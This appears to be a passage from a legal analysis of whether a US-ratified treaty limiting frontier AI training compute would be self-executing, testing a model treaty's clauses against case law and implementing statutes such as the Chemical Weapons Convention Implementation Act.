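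John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, would extend the need for legislation much further. In two 1999 articles, he argued that the framers regarded treaty-making as an executive power and meant to leave domestic lawmaking to Congress, including the House. In the strict version of his theory, no treaty can regulate a subject within Congress's legislative powers without implementing legislation. In a milder version, courts would presume that such a treaty is non-self-executing unless it clearly provides otherwise. Congress's power over interstate and foreign commerce is so broad that the strict version would require legislation for most treaties regulating private business, including almost any treaty limiting AI training.

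Yoo's concern about the House is serious, since a self-executing treaty lets the President and Senate make law without the House. But the strict version of his view does not fit the cases. Breyer's list includes decisions enforcing treaties on airline liability and trademarks, both of which Congress could have regulated under its commerce power. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court even let a treaty displace a customs statute. The milder version is closer to what some lower courts have done since *Medellín*, though the Supreme Court has not adopted it.

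### A presumption or a search for intent?

Carlos Vázquez, whose reading of section 5 was narrower than most, starts from the Supremacy Clause. He argues that because the clause covers "all Treaties", courts should presume a treaty is self-executing unless the treaty itself makes clear that legislation must come first. In his view, countries can promise future legislation under *Foster*, but judges should not find such a promise without good evidence.

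In *Self-Executing Treaties* (1988), Jordan Paust made the more radical claim that judges invented the distinction and that it contradicts the Constitution's text. His evidence includes George Washington's statement during the Jay Treaty dispute that every properly ratified treaty becomes the law of the land. But that statement does not settle what a court should do with a treaty in which the parties promise to pass a law. Such a treaty may well be the law of the land, but it requires legislation, which a court cannot pass.

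Curtis Bradley, who later helped to draft the treaty sections of the *Restatement (Fourth)*, defended the search for intent in response to *Medellín*. He argued that whether a treaty is self-executing depends on what the President and Senate intended, with no general presumption either way, and that the Supremacy Clause does not settle the question. The other countries' intentions matter less because, as Breyer also observed, they rarely care how the United States arranges its domestic law. Bradley's view explains the Senate's declarations better than Vázquez's theory does, and it is closest to current law. But the President and Senate may have had no intention about self-execution, particularly for older treaties.

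Sloss (2012), a law professor at Santa Clara, makes this weakness his main objection. He thinks courts are looking for a "fictitious intent" because they treat two questions as one. In his view, a judge should interpret the treaty to find out what the United States promised, then use the Constitution and statutes to find out which domestic officials have authority to carry out the promise. The treaty's negotiators usually considered only the first question, so a judge cannot learn the answer to the second from their words.

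Suppose a ratified treaty provides that no person shall import ivory. The Senate attached no declaration, no statute covers the subject, and the government asks a court to stop a shipment. Vázquez's presumption favours the government, since nothing in the treaty calls for legislation. Under Yoo's strict rule the government would lose, because Congress has power over foreign commerce. Bradley would look for evidence of what the President and Senate expected, perhaps in the letter that sent the treaty to the Senate, while Sloss would ask whether American law already gave anyone authority to stop the shipment. The Senate could avoid most of this argument by adding a sentence to its resolution of consent that declares whether the treaty is self-executing.

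## What a treaty on frontier AI training would require, clause by clause

No government has negotiated a treaty that limits AI training, but several groups have published texts detailed enough to test against the rules on self-execution. The two most detailed come from people who think that superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction.

### What the published drafts would require

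In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in California. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

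Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. They ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains an existing model. Governments would have to report smaller runs above 10²² FLOP in advance. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

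*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only some of which specify a threshold for computation.

To make the ban verifiable, both drafts regulate chips as well as training. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities it has declared. Inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously, and chips would have to be switched off if monitoring could not rule out prohibited training. If inspectors suspected a violation elsewhere, the country would have to let them into the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

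The drafts differ most in who makes decisions. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China each a veto. An American company planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at its facility. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets up an international agency with a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority vote.

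Both drafts also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models with less computation. Governments would have to stop people from publishing or teaching the most sensitive results. In the United States, that requirement would face a serious First Amendment challenge. The nearest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Even then, the judge relied on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

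Almost all of these duties fall on governments. The article on training commits each country to "ban and prohibit" large runs and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. The article on verifying the research limits requires each country to give a domestic agency the power to punish violators, and to pass any statutes needed to do so. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed legislation to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, so they seem to expect Congress to do the same for AI.

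One provision in both drafts makes any contract term "void and unenforceable" if it would stop a whistleblower from reporting a violation. If an AI company sued a former employee for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, a judge could apply this provision directly, much as the Second Circuit applied the New York Convention's rule on arbitration agreements. It may be the most clearly self-executing sentence in either draft, though neither group of drafters seems to have been thinking about American courts. The annotators on the book's website warn that they are not "well-versed in international law".

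### Framework conventions

Governments might not agree on numbers at the start. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. It usually states its objectives, commits the parties to take "measures" or "steps" towards them, and creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat to continue the work. The Montreal Protocol, for example, is a protocol to a 1985 framework convention on the ozone layer.

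An American court could enforce very little of the general duties. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for instance, requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" (quoted in McBride and Thierer, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, 2025), and a judge could not derive a limit on training from that wording.

Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid that includes specific obligations from the start where governments already agree. A training threshold could be one of those obligations. If the threshold came later in a protocol, the United States would have to join that protocol separately, normally with another Senate vote. This is slow, but the Senate would then have approved the threshold a court was asked to apply.

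### The model treaty

The treaty below is a made-up example. It is much shorter than the published drafts and separates kinds of promises that those drafts often combine.

- **Clause A:** No Party shall permit a training run above the threshold in its territory.
- **Clause B:** No person shall conduct a training run above the threshold.
- **Clause C:** International inspectors may enter large data centres.
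- **Clause D:** A council of the Parties may lower the threshold.
- **Clause E:** Each Party shall enact penalties for training runs above the threshold.

Suppose the treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described as an emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. It defines a large data centre as one with more computing power than 10,000 H100s. Suppose also that the United States has ratified it as an Article II treaty, but Congress has passed no law to implement it and the Senate attached no declaration on whether it is self-executing. Such a declaration would normally settle the question. Without one, a court would have to decide whether the President and Senate expected judges to apply each clause directly.

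### Clauses A and E are promises to act

Clause E is the easiest case because "Each Party shall enact penalties" is a promise to legislate, like the plant-pest convention that Justice Stevens used as an example in *Medellín*. A court cannot set the penalties itself or order Congress to set them. Someone defending the clause could ask a judge to read existing statutes consistently with it under the *Charming Betsy* canon, but the canon applies only to ambiguous statutes, and courts resolve serious doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the defendant.

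Belfield's proposal would avoid the problem by having countries first regulate large training runs under their own laws, which an international agency would then harmonise and monitor. The treaty would not have to create any domestic rule, because an American court would already have a statute to apply. Congress might not act first, but in September 2026 lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal AI department, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Such a statute could satisfy clause E if it included penalties for training above the threshold.

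Clause A is harder because it is a prohibition, and the 1987 *Restatement* suggested that promises not to do something are generally self-executing. The Supreme Court also enforced such a promise in *Ware v. Hylton*, where the treaty said that creditors would meet no legal obstacle.

In *Ware*, though, the Court only had to disregard a Virginia law that blocked the creditor's claim. An American company does not currently need the government's permission to train a large model, so there is usually no permission for a court to cancel. To stop "permitting" these runs, the government would have to prohibit them, and clause A does not specify which official would do this or how. A court would therefore probably treat the clause as non-self-executing. The case for enforcing it is strongest when the government has approved a run. If the Energy Department agreed to let a company exceed the threshold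 on a government supercomputer, a judge could set aside that agreement without inventing a system of regulation.

### Clause B could be self-executing

Clause B applies directly to the developer. It is mandatory, contains a number, and does not mention further action by governments. Scher and colleagues quote a real treaty with similar wording, the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which begins "It is prohibited to employ laser weapons". But armies are the main users of such weapons, so American courts have had little reason to decide whether a private person must obey that sentence.

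The strongest argument against self-execution comes from clause E. If the countries promised to enact penalties, they may have expected clause B to wait for the same legislation. American courts also have little experience applying arms control agreements to companies, which weighs against self-execution. A judge influenced by the lower-court decisions after *Medellín* might well decide on these grounds alone that clause B is not self-executing.

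Still, on the assumptions above, clause B is more likely than not self-executing. Clause E would have a purpose even if clause B took effect at once, because a treaty cannot create a federal crime, and Congress would still have to provide for fines and prison sentences. And the Second Circuit applied the New York Convention directly even though it had an implementing statute.

This conclusion depends on good definitions, because a developer could otherwise split one run into several, or start from an older model and count only the additional training. Both drafts try to prevent this by defining a training run broadly and specifying how to count operations, but they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written. If clause B also relied on unwritten annexes, a court would have good reason to think that the President and Senate expected further work before anyone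 enforced it.

Even a self-executing clause B would support only civil remedies. Prosecutors could not charge the company's executives, and a judge could not impose a fine that no law had set.

### Clause C and the inspection problem

Clause C gives foreign or international officials a right to enter private American property. Earlier treaties have given foreign officials legal powers on American territory. In *Wildenhus's Case* (1887), the Supreme Court accepted that a treaty letting Belgian consuls keep order aboard Belgian ships in American ports was binding law in New Jersey, although it held that the treaty did not cover a killing on board. So a court might decide that clause C is self-executing, at least in barring American officials from turning inspectors away.

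The owner of the data centre can still invoke the Fourth Amendment. The government would probably fail if it argued that the amendment does not apply to foreign inspectors, because they would be entering under American law, probably with American escorts.

The leading case on business inspections is *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A federal safety inspector sought to inspect an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho without a warrant, as a statute allowed, and the owner refused. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner. It added that the government could obtain a warrant without evidence of a violation if it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

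A few closely regulated industries have less protection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court listed only four that it had recognised: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining, and running a car junkyard. Scher and colleagues point out that federal inspectors already work permanently inside nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. These inspections are examples of what companies will tolerate, but statutes authorise them, and no comparable federal statute yet governs AI data centres.

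The Senate dealt with this problem when it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection, which is prompted by suspicion of a violation, it must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

The model treaty could not work in the same way without legislation. A judge can issue a criminal search warrant only if there is probable cause to connect the place with a crime, and exceeding the threshold would not be a crime until Congress made it one. An administrative warrant is more plausible, but judges normally issue those to agencies that a statute authorizes to inspect. The government could argue that a self-executing clause C is federal law and serves the same purpose as a statute. That is the best argument for enforcing the clause against an unwilling owner,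 but I doubt a judge would readily accept it when foreign inspectors want to enter private property.

Both drafts could also expose trade secrets. Governments would have to hand over all the training code for runs in the reporting range, and inspectors could learn a great deal about how a company trains its models. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about confidential pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The government may therefore have to compensate a company for taking its secrets, but the ruling gives the company less basis for keeping inspectors out.

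The drafts include safeguards. Scher and colleagues, for example, forbid inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training facility. But the federal statute that punishes officials for leaking trade secrets covers federal officers and employees, not inspectors who work for an international body. The treaty could not extend that law to them without an implementing statute.

### Clause D and NRDC v. EPA

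AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold would soon become too lenient. Both drafts therefore let an official change the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change can last thirty days, after which the council must approve it. A threshold could also rise, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines how parties might relax a cap in steps as safety research improves.

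In each case, a court would have to apply a number that the Senate never saw. The D.C. Circuit considered a similar problem in a dispute about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned its production in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to at their meetings. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for such uses, of which 7,659 tons could be new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that each country should take its stocks into account before authorising new production.

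The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tons, although existing American stocks were apparently at least as large as the entire allowance. It also let other users draw on those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions. The NRDC considered those decisions binding because the Clean Air Act allowed only exemptions consistent with the Protocol.

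The NRDC lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the decisions were not "law" and that federal courts could not enforce them. The Protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" on the conditions the NRDC relied on, and nothing in it suggested that later agreements would bind domestic courts.

Randolph compared the case to an imaginary treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If the countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, "No one would say that United States law has thus been made."

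He also worried that, if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed countries to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He read the statute and the Protocol in a way that avoided deciding whether such an arrangement would be unconstitutional.

The case shows a limit on the method used in *Hamdan*. Article 21 of the UCMJ incorporated a later treaty, but the Senate had at least voted on that treaty. The Clean Air Act's reference to the Protocol did not incorporate decisions that neither house had voted on. Clause D is weaker still because no statute incorporates the model treaty.

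There are good arguments that *NRDC* does not settle the matter. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned Randolph's description of such decisions as only political commitments. Randolph did not need to call them that, since a decision can bind the United States internationally without being domestic law. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited". In his view, the decisions failed mainly because they filled a gap in the Protocol instead of interpreting an unclear term.

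A developer's opponent could also distinguish the conditions in *NRDC* from the tonnage. The Protocol's own text banned production except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit". If the EPA had authorised 20,000 tons, more than the parties had permitted, a court could hardly have called that consistent with the Protocol, so the parties' number would have mattered. The judges did not have to consider this because the EPA stayed within the number. Clause D similarly requires the council to choose a number, and clause B prohibits runs above it. On this view, the council supplies a fact that the ratified rule requires, and the Senate has already agreed to the procedure.

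This is the best argument for clause D, but a court would probably reject it unless Congress had passed an implementing statute. The new number would make a private company's lawful conduct unlawful, which looks much more like making law than finding a fact. *Medellín*, decided two years after *NRDC*, also makes courts less likely to enforce an international body's decisions automatically.

An American veto would solve only part of the problem. Other countries on the 15-member council could lower the limit for American companies over the objection of the United States. The veto that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict such changes to the thirty-day emergency period. But the President's representative would cast the American vote, so the President could in effect tighten a domestic rule without Congress, which is close to what the Supreme Court refused to allow in *Medellín*.

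A court that rejected clause D could still enforce the threshold in the ratified text. This would sometimes hurt developers. If the treaty also let the council raise the threshold, and it did, an American judge might still apply the original threshold to a company that had relied on the higher one.

### A run at twice the threshold

Suppose an American company starts a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the threshold, on 100,000 H100s. By the same arithmetic that has 16 chips reaching 10²² FLOP in a week, the run would pass the threshold after about 11.7 days and finish after 23.4. The Justice Department learns of the plan on the third day and goes to court. This example assumes that the department is entitled to sue, and it treats each clause as if it were the only one in the treaty.

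Under clause A, the judge would probably dismiss the case against the company, because the company would not have broken any rule that applied to it. If the run passed the threshold, the United States would be in breach of the treaty, and the other parties could complain.

Clause B gives the government a real chance in court. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and one issued without hearing the other side can last up to 14 days. The order could let the run continue after the third day but forbid the company to go beyond 10²⁶ FLOP while the judge considered whether clause B is self-executing.

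If the government learned of the run only after the 24th day, clause B would be much less useful. It prohibits conducting a run but does not mention keeping the resulting model. A judge might order the company to delete the model to undo the violation, but the company could fairly reply that the treaty does not provide for this. Without a penalty to fear, a company might decide to finish the run quickly and argue afterwards.

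Clause C could help establish the facts if the company let inspectors in. If it refused, the government would need a warrant and would face the difficulties described above. Even a successful inspection would not allow the judge to stop the run, because clause C does not limit training.

Testing clause D requires different numbers. The company now plans a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the ratified threshold of 10²⁶. The council then lowers the threshold to 4 × 10²⁵, so the run is again twice the limit. Clause D alone gives the council this power but does not prohibit anything. Even if clause B were also in force, a court following *NRDC* would probably apply the original threshold and let the run continue.

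Clause E would give the judge no law to apply, so if prosecutors charged the company's chief executive before Congress passed an implementing statute, the judge would have to dismiss the charge.

### Could the government prove a violation?

McBride and Thierer argue that the United States should not accept any binding limits on AI. Most of their case concerns policy, but two points affect enforcement. They think that rival countries will cheat, and that developers and governments are very unlikely to grant the access to models and code that monitoring would require.

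Cheating by China would not automatically free an American developer from the treaty. In *Charlton v. Kelly* (1913), Italy asked the United States to extradite Porter Charlton, an American accused of murdering his wife in Italy. Charlton argued that Italy had broken the extradition treaty by refusing to hand over its own citizens. The Supreme Court held that a breach might entitle the American government to abandon the treaty, but the government had not done so, so the treaty remained in force. A developer who proved that China was cheating would have to persuade the President or Congress to act. Cheating would make the treaty politically fragile, which is a good reason to doubt that enforcement would last.

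The point about access is more serious. AI treaty proposals depend on tools such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no version of these tools is reliable enough yet for governments to use.

In a civil case, though, an American court can order a company to produce its training logs and electricity bills, require its engineers to testify under oath, and keep the evidence confidential. The government would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not. So the same treaty could be easier to enforce against an American company in an American court than to verify in China.

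The government has to find a training run before it can seek a court order against it, and how easily it can do so depends heavily on the treaty's threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The 100,000 chips in the example would use about 100 megawatts. Under the drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, a company could exceed the threshold by running 1,000 chips for 12 days in a building that uses about one megawatt. A court could issue the same order against that company, but the government might never know to ask for one.

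## Statutes that make treaty duties enforceable

Congress could settle most of the doubts about the model treaty by passing a statute. Since the 1980s, the United States has carried out nearly all of its multilateral treaties through legislation, either new or already in force. Some of these statutes refer to the treaty in a single phrase, so a judge has to interpret the treaty to decide the case. Others restate the treaty's duties in such detail that the judge rarely needs to look at it.

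Article 21, the provision behind *Hamdan*, uses a short phrase to make compliance with the law of war a condition of a presidential power. That kind of condition restrains officials, but it would not restrain an AI developer, who can train a model without any presidential power. Congress has used four other methods in statutes that regulate private companies.

### Banning what the treaty bans

CITES (1973), the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, controls trade in the animals and plants on its lists. Its central rule, which resembles clause A, is that governments must not allow trade in listed species except as the Convention provides. The Convention also contains a duty like clause E, to penalise prohibited trade, possession of the specimens, or both.

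Congress turned these promises between governments into a rule for importers with one sentence in section 9(c) of the Endangered Species Act. It forbids anyone subject to American jurisdiction to trade in specimens "contrary to the provisions of the Convention" or to possess specimens traded that way. Another part of the Act sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each knowing violation, before adjustment for inflation, and allows up to a year in prison for a criminal conviction.

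The government can also sue to take the goods themselves. In *United States v. 3,210 Crusted Sides of Caiman Crocodilus Yacare* (1986), it asked a federal district court in Florida to order a shipment of hides forfeited, arguing partly that importing them had violated the Convention.

*Castlewood Products v. Norton* (2004), a dispute over Brazilian mahogany, shows how a court can come to interpret the treaty in such a case. Under the Convention, an exporting country should issue a permit only if its authorities are satisfied that the exporter obtained the timber legally. Brazil's environmental agency had signed permits because Brazilian courts ordered it to, but it told American officials that it was not satisfied the timber was legally obtained. The officials detained the timber and the importers sued. The D.C. Circuit interpreted the Convention's permit requirements and ruled for the government,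 and neither side had to argue that the Convention was self-executing.

Congress could similarly prohibit any person from conducting a training run contrary to the AI treaty. A developer that exceeded the threshold would then break American law even if the treaty contained only clause A, which a court would probably not enforce against a company without such a statute. The treaty would still have to set a standard that a company can follow, as CITES does by specifying the permits that each kind of shipment needs. The Council of Europe's AI convention sets no such standard, so a ban on training models "contrary to" it would be too vague to punish anyone.

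A statute that incorporates a treaty by a short reference leaves much of the interpretation to judges, and Congress may dislike the result. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit ruled that officials could not approve exports of bobcat pelts under CITES without reliable estimates of the bobcat population. The next year Congress amended the Endangered Species Act to remove this requirement, while the United States remained a party to CITES.

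### Letting the stricter rule win

The Clean Air Act sets its own limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and these could differ from the limits in the Montreal Protocol. Section 614(b) of the Act provides that if the two conflict, "the more stringent provision shall govern". This replaces the last-in-time rule, so a company must meet the stricter limit whether it comes from the statute or the treaty, and regardless of which came later.

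The Act defines the Protocol to include amendments in force and "adjustments", which are changes to the phase-out schedules that the parties can adopt without a new ratification. But the D.C. Circuit refused in *NRDC v. EPA* to enforce the parties' other decisions, which limits what the Act brings into U.S. law.

For AI, this method would work well if both rules set numerical limits. Suppose Congress capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP and the United States then ratified a treaty with a cap of 5 × 10²⁵. A run of 8 × 10²⁵ would be under the statute's cap but over the treaty's stricter one, so it would be illegal. But if the statute limited computation and the treaty limited what a model could do, a judge would have no obvious way to decide which was stricter. Congress would also need to set penalties, as it did elsewhere in the Clean Air Act.

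### Letting a later agreement displace the statute

When Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, it left room for future agreements on nuclear energy. Section 121, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, provides that any part of the Act, or any action of the commission that regulates the nuclear industry, "shall be deemed to be of no force or effect" if it conflicts with a later international arrangement. This lasts only as long as the conflict, so the American rule applies again if the agreement ends.

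A President acting alone cannot use this section. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* defines an international arrangement as a treaty or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress", which excludes a sole executive agreement.

Even without section 121, a self-executing treaty would override an older statute. Section 121 may go further, because its wording does not require the treaty to be self-executing. A company could argue that even a treaty with no domestic force of its own cancels a conflicting order from the regulator, because Congress gave the treaty that effect.

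This method's weakness is that it cancels rules without creating any. If an AI statute expressly permitted runs up to 10²⁷ FLOP and a later treaty set a limit of 10²⁶, cancelling the permission would not make it illegal for a company to exceed the treaty's limit. The method works better in nuclear law because the Act makes it illegal to run a reactor without a licence, so an operator whose licence lapsed would have to stop. A displacement clause would therefore help an AI treaty only if Congress had already required a licence for large training runs.

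Section 122 of the Act has been more useful in practice. It directs the regulator to "give maximum effect to the policies contained in any international arrangement". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites it as one legal basis for its rules admitting International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to American plants. A similar instruction to an AI regulator would give clause C some of the domestic authority it lacks.

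### Can foreign governments change an American rule?

These statutes differ in whether they incorporate later changes to the treaty. Section 121 is a dynamic reference because it covers agreements made after Congress passed it. Section 9(c) is dynamic in practice because American officials apply the current CITES lists. The parties can add a species to those lists by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect 90 days after their meeting, except in countries that enter a reservation.

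Congress chose a static reference for methyl bromide, the pesticide in *NRDC*. The U.S. Code requires the EPA to phase it out in accordance with, "but not more stringent than", the Protocol's schedule as it stood in October 1998. This gave American producers the same deadline as their foreign competitors and left any further tightening to Congress.

A static reference, which adopts the treaty's threshold as it stands at enactment, raises little constitutional difficulty because Congress can read the rule it is adopting. But it would work poorly for AI, since a fixed threshold would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Congress could instead make it a crime to exceed whatever threshold the treaty's council sets. Foreign officials could then change what is criminal in the United States without a vote by any elected American. The Constitution gives the legislative power to Congress,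 and the nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can delegate it.

The usual reply is that Congress exercises its own power when it decides to adopt an outside rule. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), upholding a statute that applies state criminal law on military bases and other federal land, including laws that a state passes after the federal statute. The Lacey Act adopts foreign law as well, making it illegal to trade in fish or wildlife that someone took "in violation of any foreign law". In *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), a fishing captain who had broken Bahamian law argued that the Act gave legislative power to foreign governments, but the Eleventh Circuit disagreed.

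These precedents help, but neither is very close to clause D. Americans elect their state legislatures, and the Bahamas was regulating its own fish, whereas a treaty council would set a rule for what American companies do at home.

Relying on an outside lawmaker also causes trouble when that lawmaker changes its position. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions of seafood dealers who had imported lobster tails in breach of Honduran rules on size and packaging. Honduran officials first confirmed that the rules were valid, but Honduras later told the court they were not. The judges held Honduras to its first position. Three of the dealers were serving sentences of more than eight years. A court would face the same problem if an AI council withdrew a threshold as mistaken after an American had gone to prison for exceeding it.

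Delegation to an American agency is much safer, because Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* points out that the Supreme Court has only twice struck down a statute for failing this test, both times in 1935.

The Court kept the intelligible-principle test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, mainly for poor and rural customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, using estimates from a private company that runs the fund. According to *Notice & Comment*, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the challengers asked the Court to abandon the test and revive stronger limits on delegation. They lost 6–3. SCOTUSblog summarises the ruling as finding that Congress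 had guided the FCC sufficiently and that the FCC had kept all decision-making power, using the company only for non-binding advice.

The case did not involve a foreign body, but it is a good guide to drafting an AI statute. The council's role would resemble the private company's if the Commerce Department set the training threshold after considering the council's decision, but the government could not make the same argument if the council's number bound American developers automatically. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy because the President has independent constitutional authority in those fields. That reasoning is weaker support for giving power to a council that the President does not control.

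The Clean Air Act contains a workable compromise. Under section 606, if the parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up a phase-out, the EPA must adopt a faster schedule after taking public comments. In November 1992 the parties agreed to end most production of CFCs, the refrigerants that did the most damage to the ozone layer, by 1996. The Clean Air Act had allowed production until 2000. The EPA issued its rule in December 1993, so an American agency made the change and American courts could review it. But a process that takes over a year is too slow for the emergency changes in the published AI drafts, which last only thirty days. An AI statute would need to let the agency issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards.

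### The chemical weapons statute

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing precedent for a treaty on AI training. It requires governments to ban chemical weapons and to apply the ban to private persons through criminal law. It also opens private chemical plants to international inspectors, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* eighteen months later.

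Congress wrote the prohibitions into the criminal code in its own words. Section 229 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from knowingly developing, producing, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping anyone else to do so. A violator can go to prison for any term of years, and faces life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone dies. The Attorney General can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, and need only prove that a violation more likely than not occurred.

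Section 229 covers any toxic chemical not intended for a permitted purpose such as medicine, farming or industry. This breadth has helped the statute last. In 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, after attackers used one in an attempted assassination in England. Congress's list in the 1998 Act did not include them, but possessing one as a weapon was already a crime under section 229.

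Congress could similarly define an AI offence by what a model can do, so that the law would keep pace with better algorithms. Such an offence would be much harder to enforce than one defined by a numerical threshold. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly.

The remedies would fix several problems with the run at twice the threshold. The 1998 Act lets the government obtain an injunction against preparing a violation as well as committing one. With a similar power, the Justice Department could go to court on the third day without first arguing that clause B is self-executing. If the government learned of the run too late to stop it, the ban on possession would still make it unlawful for the company to keep the finished model. After a conviction, a court could also order forfeiture of property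 used in the crime, including the chips.

A civil penalty of $100,000 would be far too small. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost roughly $3 billion, so a developer could treat the penalty as a minor expense.

#### Inspections

Under the 1998 Act, a plant's owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get one of the two warrants that the Senate insisted on.

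For a routine inspection, the Act requires the government to show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection under the Convention, that the inspectorate chose it by the agreed procedure, and that the visit will stay within the time limits. If the government's affidavit covers every requirement, the judge "shall promptly issue a warrant". For a challenge inspection, the government can meet the probable-cause standard because Congress made violations of the Act crimes, which clause C could not do.

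A person who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection can go to prison for up to a year. The civil penalty is up to $48,119 a day after adjustments for inflation, according to the eCFR's *Subpart C—Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*.

The Act comes closest to enforcing the treaty directly in a provision on civil lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives federal courts jurisdiction to compel "any action required by or under this chapter or the Convention". The section does not specify who may seek such an order. The State Department's regulations describe the order as a remedy for the United States, and after *Sosa* a private company would have trouble arguing that a grant of jurisdiction also gave it a right to sue.

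Congress made several concessions to the chemical industry. An FBI agent must accompany the international inspectors, but employees of the EPA and the federal workplace safety agency may not, so a visit is less likely to turn into a pollution or safety case. Inspectors may not see a plant's financial, pricing or research data unless the Convention requires it. Congress should narrow the exception for research data in a statute on AI training, because inspectors would need a developer's training code and logs to work out how much computation it had used, and the developer could plausibly call both research data.

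#### Business secrets

The 1998 Act exempts confidential business information from public records requests. An official who wilfully discloses it can go to prison for up to five years, and Congress extended this penalty to the international inspectors. Prosecuting an inspector would still be difficult, because the Convention gives inspectors immunity that only their organisation can waive. Without an implementing statute, existing criminal law would not cover inspectors under the model treaty.

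Congress therefore gave companies a claim against the United States. A company that believes an inspector took or leaked its secrets can seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. It must first give a year's notice, during which the government pursues diplomatic and other remedies. If the company then presents enough initial evidence, the government must disprove the claim. The Act also provides for sanctions to recover the money. It bars anyone whose leak led the government to pay compensation from entering the country, along with that person's spouse and minor children.

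This would be valuable for AI, since a copied training method could be worth more than any penalty a court could collect from the inspector. It would also expose taxpayers to very large claims, which Congress might want to cap.

#### Where the Act falls short of the Convention

An implementing statute can require less than the treaty does. Under the 1998 Act, the President may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and inspectors' samples may not go to a laboratory abroad. The Convention gives a country no general right to refuse a challenge inspection on security grounds. If a President refused such an inspection, American courts would follow the statute, and the other parties could accuse the United States of a breach. Frontier AI has military uses, so members of Congress would probably demand a similar exception for training runs.

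The State Department did not publish its rules for enforcing the Act until 30 December 1999, more than two and a half years after ratification. A developer could complete many training runs in that time.

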